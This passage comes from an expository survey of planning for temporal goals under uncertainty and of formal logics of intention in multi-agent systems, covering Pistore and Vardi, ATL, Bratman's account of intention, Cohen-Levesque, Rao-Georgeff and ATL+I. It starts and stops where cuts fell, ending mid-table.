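The orders in the middle matter for goals about keeping or repeating a condition. Suppose the block can also fall back onto the table after the robot has lifted it, and the plan is to grip whenever the block is on the table. This plan satisfies AE. F G held, since the friendly player can let the robot lift the block and keep it. It does not satisfy AEAE… F G held, because the hostile player can make the robot drop the block on each of his turns. But it does satisfy AEAE… G F held, because the friendly player can let the robot lift the block again each time. Pistore and Vardi make the same comparison with a robot that stacks three blocks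 into a tower on a table that someone may bump.

### Why reaching a goal has only three degrees

For a goal F q, where q is a condition on a single state, the eight degrees collapse to three. Once the friendly player has a turn, he can bring about q at once if that is possible at all, and no later event can make F q false again. All four orders that begin with E are therefore equivalent, as are AE, AEA and AEAE…. The three degrees are those of weak, strong cyclic and strong planning. (In an early passage, Pistore and Vardi write that A. F p and AE. F p are equivalent. This is a slip, since gripping until the block holds satisfies only the second, and their later results distinguish the two.)

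Goals of the form G q also have three degrees, but for the opposite reason. If the hostile player can violate G q at all, he can do so as soon as he has a turn, and the friendly player cannot undo this afterwards. The intermediate degree is EA. G q, which means that, if the outcomes are favourable, q stays true until the robot reaches a position from which the plan keeps it true whatever happens.

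### The cost of computing a plan

When outcomes are certain, an automaton that reads one sequence of states is enough. When they are uncertain, Pistore and Vardi use automata that read trees. They translate the goal into an automaton that accepts exactly the trees that satisfy it, then combine this automaton with the domain so that it accepts only those that are also execution trees of possible plans. If the combined automaton accepts a tree, that tree describes a plan.

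Planning in their language is 2EXPTIME-complete, meaning that the worst-case time grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula φ. Strong planning for LTL goals already has this complexity, because it includes the problem of synthesising a program that meets an LTL specification in every environment, so the intermediate degrees of success do not make the worst case worse. Weak planning is PSPACE-complete, which is easier, because it only requires finding one suitable path.

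Pistore and Vardi expect the complexity to be tolerable in many applications, because domains tend to be large but goals short. For a fixed goal, their bound is indeed polynomial in the number of states, but the degree can grow exponentially with the length of the goal. Even a moderately long goal could therefore require too much computation in a large domain.

### The gripper as a game against nature

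We can compare these plans with coalition formulas by treating the robot as agent r and adding nature as agent n, as Jamroga suggests for uncertain outcomes. Whenever the robot grips, nature's move determines whether the block holds.

Two of the three kinds of plan have exact counterparts among coalition formulas. A strong plan exists if and only if ⟨⟨r⟩⟩F held is true, and a weak plan exists if and only if ⟨⟨r,n⟩⟩F held is true. For a weak plan, the robot's part of the joint strategy is the plan, and nature's part selects outcomes that let the plan reach its goal. The correspondence extends to every LTL goal φ, with A. φ becoming ⟨⟨r⟩⟩φ and E. φ becoming ⟨⟨r,n⟩⟩φ.

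For strong cyclic planning, the natural candidate is

```
⟨⟨r⟩⟩G ⟨⟨r,n⟩⟩F held
```

which seems to express that the robot can act so that success always remains possible. It is true at the table. But the robot can make it true by waiting for ever, because the inner operator lets it drop its strategy and start gripping. Gripping would keep success possible as well, but the formula gives the robot no reason to prefer it to waiting.

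With this gripper, the formula at least has the right truth value, since a strong cyclic plan does exist. If the block is fragile, even the truth value is wrong:

```
table  --wait--> table
table  --grip--> held, or broken if the block slips
broken --wait--> broken
```

The formula is still true at the table because the robot can wait, but there is now no strong cyclic plan. If a plan ever has the robot grip, the block may break, after which success is impossible, and if the robot never grips, it never holds the block.

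An algorithm for finding strong cyclic plans shows what the formula leaves out. It starts with X as the set of all states and repeats two steps:

1. Let Y contain the goal states in X. Keep adding states of X that have an action whose results are all in X and include at least one state already in Y.
2. When no more states can join Y, replace X with Y. Stop if this changes nothing.

For the ordinary gripper, "table" joins Y because gripping leads to "held" or back to "table". For the fragile block, "table" joins Y in the first round, but "broken" does not. In the second round, gripping is no longer allowed because it can lead to "broken", which is now outside X. Waiting does not lead towards the goal, so "table" drops out. Every round except the last removes at least one state, so the algorithm runs in polynomial time in the size of the explicit model.

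The first step requires a single action that is safe and has a chance of success. The candidate formula states these requirements in separate ability claims, so the robot can meet them with different actions. It can wait to stay safe, and it could grip to have a chance of success.

### Two repairs

One repair is to make strategies binding. Suppose the robot has committed to gripping until it holds the block. The inner claim ⟨⟨r,n⟩⟩F held then concerns only nature's choices, because the robot has none left. The inner claim is true at every point, so the whole formula is true. Waiting forever no longer makes the formula true, because the inner claim is false if the robot can only wait. With the fragile block, every strategy fails, which is the correct result. Ågotnes and colleagues name AI planning as a field that naturally assumes binding strategies.

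Logics with binding strategies take a lot of computation to check in general. *Augmenting ATL with strategy contexts* (Laroussinie and Markey, 2015) studies a version of ATL in which an inner strategy quantifier does not reset the strategies agents have already chosen. Checking a formula with k nested quantifiers is k-EXPTIME-complete, so each further level of nesting adds an exponential to the worst-case time. Strong cyclic planning for a simple reach goal needs only a small part of this expressive power, which is why the iteration above can be much faster.

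The other repair keeps ordinary strategies but rules out extreme bad luck. Call an execution unfair if the robot grips infinitely often and the block slips every time. To express this, the states must record failed attempts. Let a slip lead to a new state in which the proposition "slip" is true and from which the robot can grip again. The fairness condition is then G F slip → F held, and the robot has to achieve its goal on every path that meets it:

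```
⟨⟨r⟩⟩( (G F slip → F held) → F held )
```

This simplifies to ⟨⟨r⟩⟩(F held ∨ G F slip). The robot must either succeed or keep trying forever. It can do this by always gripping, but not by waiting. If a slip breaks the block, it can't do this at all.

The same idea works in larger domains if the fairness condition covers every uncertain action. An execution is fair if, when the robot takes an action infinitely often in the same state, every possible result of that action occurs infinitely often. Suppose the robot follows a strong cyclic plan that depends only on the current state. If a fair execution never reached the goal, some state would recur infinitely often. The plan can lead from that state to the goal, and by fairness each step along the route would eventually occur, so the execution would reach the goal after all. Conversely, a plan that is not strong cyclic has a partial execution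 after which it can no longer reach the goal, so every fair continuation fails.

One can also build fairness into the model, so that ability claims concern only fair paths. Alur and colleagues consider weak fairness, where a choice that is always available from some point on must be taken infinitely often, and strong fairness, where this holds for every choice that is available infinitely often. They show that checking ATL formulas still takes polynomial time under weak fairness and can be done in PSPACE under strong fairness.

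### Testing Pistore and Vardi's conjecture

Pistore and Vardi write that there is no obvious way to express the goals in their language in ATL*, and conjecture that each language can express things the other cannot. How the two languages compare depends on whether the formulas describe a given plan or the domain in which one is looking for a plan.

The conjecture is false if the plan is given and both languages describe its execution tree. Pistore and Vardi cite a result of Berwanger, Grädel and Kreutzer that every goal in Pistore and Vardi's language has an equivalent in CTL*. Jamroga and Murano (2014) explain in *On Module Checking and Strategies* that CTL* is part of ATL*. ATL* can therefore express all of these goals, though it may need enormous formulas, because no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the size of the formulas that the known translation produces.

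For the existence of a plan, the conjecture is right. Consider two workshops with a fragile block. In the first, the robot can wait, grip softly or grip hard. In the second, it can only wait or grip hard. Nature is either kind or unkind:

| Robot's action at the table | Nature is kind | Nature is unkind |
|---|---|---|
| wait | table | table |
| grip softly (first workshop only) | held | table |
| grip hard | held | broken |

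The states "held" and "broken" are permanent. In the first workshop, gripping softly until the block is held is a strong cyclic plan. The second workshop has none, because a hard grip may break the block.

Yet every ATL* formula has the same truth value at the table in both workshops, as one can check for each coalition:

- If the robot acts alone, it loses nothing by waiting instead of gripping softly. Waiting leads only to "table", which is also a possible result of a soft grip, so it guarantees at least as much.
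- If the robot and nature act together, they can get the result of a soft grip in another way, by combining a hard grip with kind nature or by waiting.
- If nature acts alone, the soft grip adds no new result to either of its choices.
- If the coalition is empty, the claim is about all paths, and these are the same in both workshops.

So no ATL* formula can express that a strong cyclic plan exists. A soft grip is no better than waiting if nature is hostile, and no better than a hard grip if nature is friendly. It is useful only if nature is sometimes hostile and sometimes friendly, and ATL* has no operator for that case. The fairness formula in the last section does not contradict this, because it relies on a state that records the slip, whereas in the table above a slip after a soft grip leads back to the same state as waiting.

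For the other half of the conjecture, we can use the earlier example of an agent that chooses once between a branch with p and a branch with q. In that example, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F p ∧ ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F q is true at the start, but deleting either branch makes it false. No goal α. φ behaves like this, because when all outcomes are certain, a plan for α. φ exists exactly when some path satisfies φ, and that path still exists in one of the two smaller models.

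Jamroga and Murano reached a related result for module checking, which asks whether a system satisfies a CTL or CTL* formula however its environment restricts its own choices. In their example, a cash machine accepts deposits, but the property that someone can deposit money fails if no customer in the queue ever wants to. Many researchers had assumed that ATL* covers this problem. Jamroga and Murano doubted this because module checking for CTL is EXPTIME-complete, while checking ATL formulas takes only polynomial time. They show that ATL* needs two additions to cover module checking: long-term commitment to strategies, and strategies that permit more than one action at a given point. Planning needs only the first, because a plan prescribes a single action at each point.

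### Planning for CTL goals

Pistore and Traverso proposed in 2001 using CTL formulas as planning goals, so that the planner looks for a plan whose execution tree satisfies the formula. For the gripper, A F held requires a strong plan, E F held a weak one, and A G E F held a strong cyclic one. The last goal resembles the unsuccessful coalition formula, but its E quantifies only over executions of the chosen plan, so a plan that waits forever does not satisfy it.

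The requirement that a system can always be reset also has the form A G E F, and "CTL* Synthesis via LTL Synthesis" (2017) uses it as an example of what LTL cannot express.

For strong cyclic planning, however, A G E F held is sometimes too demanding. Suppose the robot hands the block to a customer, who leaves with it. The robot has achieved F held, but it can never hold the block again, so A G E F held is false. Success should have to remain possible only until the robot first holds the block. CTL can express this with a weak form of "until", but there is no equally simple method for other temporal goals, because CTL and CTL* evaluate the part after E from the current moment onwards, without taking into account what the plan has already achieved. Pistore and Vardi's quantifiers evaluate the goal on the whole execution from its start.

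CTL, however, can combine requirements of different strengths. The goal A G ¬broken ∧ A G E F held requires that the robot never break the block and always keep success possible, and the soft grip satisfies it. In Pistore and Vardi's language, one order of turns applies to the whole formula, so requirements of different strengths cannot be combined. Pistore and Vardi call this the language's most serious limitation compared with CTL and CTL*.

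### Differences of notation and differences of substance

Some of the contrasts between planning and ATL are only notational. An action with several possible results is the same as an action whose result depends on nature's choice, and a plan is a strategy for the robot. Even the intermediate degree for maintaining a condition can be expressed in plain ATL, since a plan for EA. G q exists exactly when ⟨⟨r,n⟩⟩(q U ⟨⟨r⟩⟩G q) is true. The equivalence holds even though the robot can change strategy, because it changes only once and the two strategies together form a single plan.

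The following differences remain however one writes the formulas:

| | Planning for a temporal goal | ATL and ATL* |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | one planner, following one plan | any coalition, and a nested claim may name a different one |
| Who opposes | nature, which is as hostile as the goal specifies | all outsiders, who may do anything |
| What the formula asserts | a condition on the executions of a plan, so it has no truth value until there is a plan | that a successful strategy exists |
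| What "still possible" means inside the formula | possible if the agent keeps to its plan | possible if the named agents choose a new strategy |
| What the algorithm returns | a plan for the whole goal | the states where the formula is true and, in Jamroga's version, a plan for the outermost claim only |

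## Bratman's account of intention and its formal versions

A successful strategy can exist without anyone having adopted it. In the rocket example, agents 2 and 3 can keep the rocket in London forever, and they can also send it to Paris, but we can't infer from these abilities which they have decided to do. In the philosopher Michael Bratman's account, an intention is the state of having settled on a course of action. This account is the philosophical basis of BDI agents.

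### Plans with gaps in them

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman asks why people bother to have intentions about the future. One reason is that deliberation takes time, so it helps to decide some things before the moment of action. The other is that people need to coordinate their activities with other people's and with their own later ones.

In his example, he intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. This is a partial plan, because he has not yet decided how to get to the airport. Such intentions play three roles:

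- They pose problems. He needs a way to get to the airport, and this determines which options are worth considering.
- They filter options. He also plans to meet an old friend in the afternoon, which rules out the afternoon limousine. He can still take a taxi or a bus after the meeting, and he chooses between them by weighing speed and convenience against cost.
- They control conduct. If he plans to take a taxi at six and sees that it is six, he will normally at least try to take one.

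The first role requires means-end coherence, so the agent must fill in his plan by the time he believes the details are needed. The second requires strong consistency, so he must be able to carry out all his plans together if his beliefs are true. Desires need not meet this requirement. Bratman (1984) points out in *Two Faces of Intention* that someone who knows he has time for only one can still want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, but it would be irrational for him to intend both.

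In *BDI Logics*, Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015) mention an exception to the filter. An option may contradict a belief if the agent would drop that belief on choosing the option. Suppose I believe that my car will stay in the garage today, and my only reason is that I have no plan to use it. Driving to work contradicts this belief, but I can still consider it.

### When to reconsider

Intentions would be of little use if people constantly reconsidered them. Bratman argues that Donald Davidson overlooked the time and effort that reconsidering takes. Davidson had compared an intention to an interim report, a judgement based on present beliefs that the agent has no special reason to keep once those beliefs turn out to be wrong.

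Suppose you have decided to go to the theatre and learn on the way that you could hear a string quartet instead. If you stopped to think, you might find the quartet slightly better, but you would have to check how it fits with your other plans for the evening. If the gain doesn't justify the effort of working this out, it is reasonable to go to the theatre, even though you would reasonably have chosen the quartet if you had started from scratch. You do have to reconsider if you come to believe you cannot get to the theatre.

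People rarely calculate whether reconsidering an intention is worthwhile, and instead rely on habits. Bratman judges a habit by its expected long-term effects. If a habit is reasonable by this standard, it can be reasonable to act on it even when reconsidering would have led to a better result. He restricts this argument to cases in which the agent doesn't stop to deliberate, because he wants to avoid a version of rule worship, where people follow a useful rule even when they can see that breaking it would be better. He conjectures that the unrestricted version may be more appropriate for designing an artificial planner with limited resources.

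### The two bombers

Bratman's best-known example of a side effect involves two bomber pilots. Terror Bomber plans to terrorise the enemy by bombing a school and killing the children in it. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant and knows that the explosion will kill the children in the school next door. Both expect the same deaths, and their missions would weaken the enemy equally. The Information Philosopher's *Double Effect* traces the case to Elizabeth Anscombe's descriptions of terror bombing in the Second World War and to similar cases by Jonathan Bennett.

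The three roles of intention distinguish the two pilots. Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the children, for instance by finding out when they are at school. He has to reject any other operation that would lead the enemy to evacuate them. If he learns in the air that they have moved, he will look for them elsewhere. None of this applies to Strategic Bomber. He may have weighed the deaths before deciding on his mission, but his plan still works if the children leave. So although he expects to kill them, he does not intend to.

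Some moral philosophers use this distinction to argue that Strategic Bomber's mission might be permissible while Terror Bomber's is not. The Information Philosopher quotes Bratman as noting that one can accept the psychological distinction without giving it so much moral weight.

### Trying to hit two targets

One might think that whatever people do intentionally, they also intend. Bratman argues against this with three video games, in each of which a skilled player tries to guide a missile into a target:

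1. The player doubts that he will succeed, but he hits the target through skill. He hits it intentionally.
2. He plays two such games at once, one with each hand. He hits target 1 and misses target 2. He still hits target 1 intentionally.
3. The two games are linked, and he knows that he cannot hit both targets, because the machines shut down if both are about to be hit. There is a reward for hitting either one. He plays both games to improve his chances, and hits target 1.

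In the third case, the player again hits target 1 intentionally. If this required him to intend to hit target 1, he would also have to intend to hit target 2, because he tries equally hard to hit each. But he knows that he cannot hit both, so the two intentions would violate strong consistency. Since his strategy is reasonable, Bratman concludes that the player has neither intention.

A critic could say that the player must intend to hit each target to have the best chance of the reward. Bratman answers that he only needs to try to hit each one. A critic could also say that the player intentionally hits one of the two targets, rather than target 1 in particular. That would be right if he had fired a single shot in their general direction. But he watches each target separately and adjusts his aim to it, and he stops trying to hit target 1 because he sees that he has hit it.

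Side effects can also be intentional without being intended. A marathon runner may know that the race will wear out his shoes, which are a family heirloom. If he notices this while running, Bratman would say that he wears them out intentionally. But he does not intend to, since he isn't looking for ways to wear them out.

Bratman also rejects the view that people must believe they will do what they intend. For example, he may intend to stop at a bookshop on the way home while knowing that he tends to ride his bicycle on automatic pilot. He does not believe that he will stop, but he still intends to.

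### Seven tests

These arguments suggest the following tests for a formal account of intention:

| Test | What the account should deliver | Example |
|---|---|---|
| means | an agent that intends an end looks for means to it in time | getting to the airport |
| filter | all the agent's intentions could succeed together if its beliefs were true | the afternoon limousine |
| conduct | the agent tries to act when the time comes | the taxi at six |
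| stability | an intention survives when reconsidering is not worth the cost, but the agent can give it up | the string quartet |
| doubt | the agent can intend something without believing that it will succeed | the bookshop |
| side effects | the agent need not intend a known consequence, however firmly it expects it | the two bombers |
| aiming | the agent can try for a result without intending that result | the linked games |

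### Intention as a persistent goal

Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is Choice with Commitment* (1990), define intention in terms of belief, preference, time and action. The version here is the slightly simplified one that Meyer and colleagues give. Each possible world has a single future, as in LTL. An agent believes φ (written Bel φ) if φ is true in every world compatible with its beliefs. It selects some of these worlds as preferred, and Pref φ means that φ is true in all the preferred ones. Intention then takes three steps:

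```
AGoal φ   =  Pref F φ  ∧  Bel ¬φ
PGoal φ   =  AGoal φ  ∧  ( AGoal φ  U  (Bel φ ∨ Bel G ¬φ) )
Intend φ  =  PGoal φ  ∧  Bel F (the agent does something that results in φ)
```

An agent has an achievement goal (AGoal) φ if it prefers that φ become true and believes that φ is false now. A persistent goal (PGoal) is an achievement goal that the agent keeps until it believes that φ is true or that φ will never be true. To intend φ, the agent must also expect to bring φ about by an action of its own.

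This builds stability into the definition, but it makes a present intention depend on the future. Suppose someone decides in autumn to visit Paris in spring, books a hotel, and drops the idea in January on a whim. According to the definition, she never intended to go. The definition also rules out giving up an intention for a much better alternative. Cohen and Levesque's more flexible version also lets the agent drop a goal when it believes some specified condition is true. This helps only if the agent specified the right condition in advance.

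The account fails the test of doubt. Each world has only one future, so the last part of the definition means that the agent believes it *will* succeed. In the bookshop example, Bratman does not believe this.

Side effects are a harder problem. Cohen and Levesque set out to show that agents need not intend all the side effects they foresee, and their definition does allow exceptions. But suppose agent 1 of the rocket example is in state 6, in London with a full tank, and intends to fly to Paris. It knows that the rocket will arrive with an empty tank. We can then reason as follows:

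- In every world that agent 1 prefers, the rocket gets to Paris, so the tank becomes empty.
- Agent 1 believes that the tank is not empty now, so an empty tank is one of its achievement goals.
- If agent 1 does not change its mind about the fuel before landing, it keeps this goal until it believes the tank is empty.
- Agent 1 expects to empty the tank by its own action, namely moving the rocket.

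The definition therefore implies that agent 1 intends to empty the tank. It also implies that Strategic Bomber intends to kill the children if he keeps expecting their deaths until the bombs fall.

The exceptions arise when the agent changes its beliefs. If agent 1 learned before take-off that a new engine would leave fuel in the tank, it would drop the goal of emptying the tank, so this goal would not be persistent. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, object that this does not cover an agent that never changes its mind. A defender could answer that agent 1 would give up the goal of emptying the tank if it learned of such an engine, but would still want to get to Paris. We want to capture this difference, but a definition that considers only the actual future cannot express it.

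Meyer and colleagues find it surprising that Cohen and Levesque define intention in terms of other attitudes, because Bratman had argued that intentions are not reducible to desires and beliefs. I think the definition's failure on the tests is a stronger objection than its reduction of intention to other attitudes. Bratman calls his case in *Two Faces of Intention* indirect, since it relies on showing that a theory with separate intentions works better, so a definition that passed all the tests would be a good reply to him.

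### Goals and intentions over branching time

Rao and Georgeff treat intention as an attitude separate from beliefs and goals. Each of their possible worlds is a tree of futures instead of a single line. The branches represent the choices available to the agent, and having several trees represents its uncertainty about the facts. Rao and Georgeff call CTL's path quantifiers E and A "optional" and "inevitable".

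The agent has a set of belief trees, a set of goal trees and a set of intention trees. BEL φ, GOAL φ and INTEND φ mean that φ is true in every tree of the corresponding set. Pruning links the three sets. For every belief tree, at least one goal tree must result from cutting away some of its branches, and for every goal tree, at least one intention tree must result in the same way. Any path in a pruned tree was already in the original, so

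```
INTEND(E F φ)  →  GOAL(E F φ)  →  BEL(E F φ)
```

An agent can therefore intend only what it believes possible, but it can still doubt that it will succeed.

It also passes the filter test. If an agent intends both A F p and A F q, every path in its intention trees achieves p and q, so the agent must believe that at least one path achieves both. In contrast, an agent can be able to achieve p and able to achieve q even if no path achieves both.

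The pruning condition requires a goal tree for every belief tree, but it allows further goal and intention trees that do not come from any belief tree. This is how the logic deals with side effects. Agent 1 can have an intention tree in which the rocket flies to Paris and still has fuel. It then does not intend to empty the tank, even if it always believes that the flight will empty it.

This gives the right answer for a strange reason, since agent 1's intention trees now include one that it believes impossible. Rao and Georgeff point out that the agent can still use its beliefs about side effects when it plans. For example, someone who intends to have a tooth filled can bring a painkiller without intending the pain. The logic permits the distinction between the two bombers but does not explain it in terms of what each would do.

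The method also fails for consequences that follow by logic alone. An agent in this system intends every logical truth and everything that its intentions logically imply. Rao and Georgeff accept this as a problem that most possible-worlds logics share, and mention a weaker semantics that would partly solve it.

### Three policies for dropping an intention

Instead of putting persistence into the definition of intention, Rao and Georgeff add it as a separate axiom, so that different agents can have different policies. If an agent intends A F φ, it keeps this intention on every path until the following is true:

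```
blind:          BEL φ
single-minded:  BEL φ  or  ¬BEL(E F φ)
open-minded:    BEL φ  or  ¬GOAL(E F φ)
```

Suppose agent 1 intends to get the cargo to Paris:

| What happens | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| agent 1 believes the cargo is in Paris | may drop it | may drop it | may drop it |
| agent 1 no longer believes the cargo can get there | keeps it | may drop it | may drop it |
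| delivery is possible but no longer a goal | keeps it | keeps it | may drop it |

The open-minded agent may drop the intention in the second row because an agent can have only goals that it believes possible.

A further axiom requires every agent to give up each intention eventually, so that it does not put things off forever. A blindly committed agent may give up an intention only once it believes it has succeeded, so under this axiom it must eventually believe that. If its beliefs are always true, it must also succeed. Rao and Georgeff note that this result holds whether or not the agent acts on its intentions. The axioms thus rule out failure instead of describing how an agent deals with it. If agent 3 never fuels the rocket, a blindly committed agent 1 must end up with a false belief or break one of the axioms.

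A more useful theorem is that a single-minded agent will come to believe it has succeeded if it performs only actions it intends and keeps its beliefs about what those actions will achieve. This also answers Drew McDermott's Little Nell problem, in which a rescuer intends to save Nell from an approaching train, concludes that she will therefore be safe, and drops the intention because nothing is left to do. Rao and Georgeff's agent can work out that it may fail if it stops acting on its intention, so it has no reason to drop the intention.

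None of the three policies accounts for the time and effort that reconsidering takes. A single-minded agent on its way to the theatre ignores the string quartet, however good it is. An open-minded agent may switch if its goals change, but the logic does not determine when its goals should change. Rao and Georgeff leave the question of how agents form and reconsider intentions to other work.

The two accounts score as follows:

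| Test | Cohen and Levesque | Rao and Georgeff |
|---|---|---|
| means | no | no |
| filter | yes | yes |
| conduct | no | yes, for single actions |
| stability | yes, but too rigid | yes, but blind to the cost of reconsidering |
| doubt | no | yes |
| side effects | only if the agent's beliefs change | yes, except for logical consequences |
| aiming | no | partly |

Both formal versions fail the test of means because an agent can satisfy all the formulas without ever looking for a way to achieve its end. Rao and Georgeff's version passes the test of conduct because it has an axiom that an agent that intends to do a single action now does it, though it may not succeed.

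This separation of doing from succeeding also helps with the linked games, because the player can intend to shoot at a target without intending that the shot succeed. This is close to Bratman's suggestion that the player intends to try. However, the logic allows only one action at a time, so it must treat the two shots as a single action. In Cohen and Levesque's logic, the player cannot prefer to hit each target, since no world compatible with his beliefs contains both hits. He can only prefer to hit one or the other, which doesn't capture that he is aiming at each.

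### A program that stores and advances intentions

The two logics leave out the procedures a working agent needs for finding means and choosing actions. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) sketched an architecture that represents beliefs, desires and intentions directly, for agents with limited resources. In most later BDI systems, the agent's goals were simple conditions to achieve. The Procedural Reasoning System of 1987 also had goals of keeping a condition true, but programmers had to write the code that enforced them. Yao and colleagues describe their approach as the first in which an agent manages several temporal goals at once on its own.

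Their goals combine F, G and U with "and" and "or", and the agent evaluates them on finite sequences of states. They leave out X to avoid assuming when the next moment occurs. The program translates each goal into a reward machine, an automaton that also gives out rewards, like the one described earlier for the Mars rover.

An intention is a stack of records, which Yao and colleagues call intents. Each contains five items:

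- a temporal goal
- the goal's reward machine
- the machine's current state
- the event the agent is now trying to bring about
- the plan it is using to do so

Suppose the rover has to do a soil experiment in a certain cell and later return to base, expressed as the goal F (exp ∧ F at_base). The machine for this goal starts by waiting for the experiment, so the agent chooses the experiment as its next event and selects a plan for it. The plan begins with a subgoal, to reach the cell without entering a hole. The agent puts an intent for this subgoal on top of the stack and works on it. When the rover arrives, the agent removes this intent and returns to the one below. After the experiment, the machine for the original goal waits for the return to base. Once the rover is back, the goal is complete and the agent drops the intention.

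After each observation, the agent updates the machines in all its intentions, including those it is not working on. So if the rover has done five experiments, a single return to base completes all five goals. The agent drops a goal when it achieves the goal or violates a condition that the goal required it to maintain.

The program uses Monte Carlo tree search to choose which intention to advance. It simulates many random ways of continuing its intentions and totals the rewards for the goals each simulation satisfies. It then takes the step that led to the best result.

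This also allows the agent to use plans that ignore some of its goals. In the experiments, the plans for moving follow a shortest path and ignore holes, but the search rejects a plan if the simulation shows the rover falling into one. Programmers wrote some of these plans, and others came from reinforcement learning.

The tests used a grid of 21 by 21 cells with ten holes and a base in the centre. The battery held 50 units, and every action except recharging used one. The rover had to recharge at some point, never let the battery run out, and carry out between 8 and 15 experiments at random locations. It could recharge only once. Yao and colleagues ran each setting 50 times:

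| Experiments requested | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average completed | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 11.9 | 12.75 | 13.6 | 14.5 |

Entering a hole or running out of power carried an infinite penalty, and the averages were finite, so neither can have happened in any of the 400 runs. With 15 experiments, choosing the next plan took about 50 milliseconds on a laptop-class processor.

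With 12 or more experiments, some grids may have had no solution that included them all. Yao and colleagues did not compute the best possible score, so we cannot tell how many experiments were missing because of the search. They also did not run a rival scheduler on these tasks. They want to use learned plans mainly in environments where actions have uncertain results, but every action in the test had a certain result.

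The architecture does well on Bratman's test of means, since the agent fills in its plans step by step as it carries them out. It also handles side effects. The program stores each goal explicitly, so draining the battery does not become a goal just because every movement drains it.

However, it has no filter, so the rover accepts all 15 experiments even if it cannot complete them all, and the search then selects which to skip. In this respect its "intentions" are more like the player's attempts to hit the two linked targets. When the goal is only to reach something, its policy for dropping intentions is also close to blind commitment. If a location becomes inaccessible, the machine for F exp keeps waiting, because no event violates the goal. The search may stop spending time on that goal, but the intention stays in the agent's memory.

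Later work has focused on how agents get their plans. Léveillé computes them in advance from ATL goals. Another approach, LTLf synthesis, computes a strategy that achieves an LTLf goal however the environment behaves. *Incremental LTLf Synthesis* (2026) cites a paper that applies LTLf synthesis to an agent whose intentions change. According to the survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025), the agent in most BDI systems still chooses from plans fixed in advance.

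## Reading an agent's goals off its intended strategy

The Mars rover's program stores each of its goals as a formula. In ATL+I, a 2005 logic by Jamroga and colleagues, the model instead records only which actions each agent intends to take in each state. The agent's goals follow from what those actions guarantee.

### Marking the intended actions

For each agent a, ATL+I adds a relation I_a to the concurrent game structure. If I_a links state q to action α, then a possibly intends to do α in q. Agents do only what they intend, so agent a takes only the available actions that I_a links to the current state.

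An agent can have several marked actions in one state. This may mean that the agent has not decided between them, or that the modeller does not know what the agent has decided. Jamroga and colleagues allow both readings, but assume the first when they define goals. Under the second, an observer who knows only part of an agent's strategy would miss some of its goals.

Strategies in ATL+I depend on the current state, and they too may permit more than one action in a given state. The strategy "nop" (short for "no operation") permits only idling, while "any" permits every available action.

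The marks change the meaning of ability claims. A coalition's strategy may now use only actions that its members intend, and the outsiders also do only what they intend. If agent 3 intends to idle in every state, ⟨⟨1,3⟩⟩F caP is false at state 1, even though agents 1 and 3 could deliver the cargo if agent 3 changed its mind. ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩φ now means that φ is true on every path where all agents act as they intend.

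### Supposing that an agent follows a strategy

The formula (str_a σ)φ means that φ would be true if agent a intended strategy σ. To evaluate it, one erases all of a's marks, marks the actions that σ permits, and evaluates φ in the resulting model.

Suppose we know nothing about the agents' intentions in the rocket example, so that every action is marked. Then (str_3 nop)⟨⟨2⟩⟩G ¬caR is true at state 1. If agent 3 always idles, agent 2 can keep the cargo out of the rocket by voting to unload at every step, because only agent 1 can vote to load it. Without the assumption that agent 3 idles, ⟨⟨2⟩⟩G ¬caR is false at state 1, since agents 1 and 3 could outvote agent 2.

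If we suppose that everyone follows "any", we discard all information about intentions, so ability claims have their ordinary ATL meaning. For A = {1,2,3}, the formula (str_A any)⟨⟨1,3⟩⟩F caP is true at state 1 even if agent 3 is lazy.

A new supposition about an agent replaces the old one, so (str_a σ)(str_a τ)φ is equivalent to (str_a τ)φ. Binding strategies delete actions for good, whereas ATL+I changes only the marks, so a single formula can combine a commitment with the power to abandon it. With B as the coalition {2,3}, this formula is true at state 1:

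```
(str_B nop) ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ( roL  ∧  (str_B any) ⟨⟨2,3⟩⟩F roP )
```

If agents 2 and 3 idle, the rocket stays in London forever, although at every point they could still send it to Paris. Jamroga and colleagues point out that no formula expressing both facts can be true in a logic that removes the unintended actions. Ordinary ATL can express that agents 2 and 3 have some strategy that keeps the rocket in London while leaving them able to send it to Paris, but it cannot express that idling is such a strategy.

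These additions require little computing time. To check an ability claim, the algorithm temporarily deletes all unmarked actions and runs the usual ATL procedure on what remains. The running time is still proportional to the number of transitions in the model multiplied by the length of the formula.

### Intending to do and intending to be

In most earlier theories, an agent intends to be in a situation with some property, such as having the cargo in Paris. People also intend to do things, such as load the cargo. Cohen and Levesque derived such intentions to act from an agent's beliefs and preferences. ATL+I starts from intentions to act and uses them to derive which situations the agent intends to be in.

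The formula Int_a σ is true at a state if a's marked actions there are exactly those that σ permits, so it concerns only that state. For example, a diligent agent 3 would fuel the rocket whenever the tank is empty and otherwise idle. At state 1, where the tank is empty, Int_3 nop is true of the lazy agent 3 but false of the diligent one. At state 2, where the tank is full, it is true of both.

Jamroga and colleagues call intentions to be "goals". Their definition has two halves:

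```
Goal_A φ   =   (str_outsiders any) ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩φ   ∧   ¬ (str_everyone any) ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩φ
```

The first half requires φ to be true on every path on which the members of A act as they intend, whatever the outsiders do. The second requires φ to be false on at least one path if everyone, including the members of A, could act in any way. This rules out goals such as "the rocket is always in London or Paris", which no agent can influence.

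Here φ is a path formula. An agent may intend φ to be true in the next state (X φ), at some point (F φ) or forever (G φ), and these are three different goals. Jamroga and colleagues write that a goal describes the courses of action an agent intends "to take part in (or bring about)".

### The goals of a lazy agent

Suppose that agent 3 is lazy and always idles, and that the system is in state 1, with the rocket and the cargo in London and the tank empty. Jamroga and colleagues conclude that agent 3 has the goal G roL, meaning that the rocket always stays in London. Only agent 3 can fuel the rocket, so if it idles, the tank stays empty and the rocket never leaves, whatever agents 1 and 2 do. G roL is not inevitable, because if agent 3 fueled the rocket, agent 1 could then fly it to Paris.

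The same test gives agent 3 other goals:

| Path formula | Inevitable if agent 3 always idles? | Inevitable in any case? | Goal of agent 3? |
|---|---|---|---|
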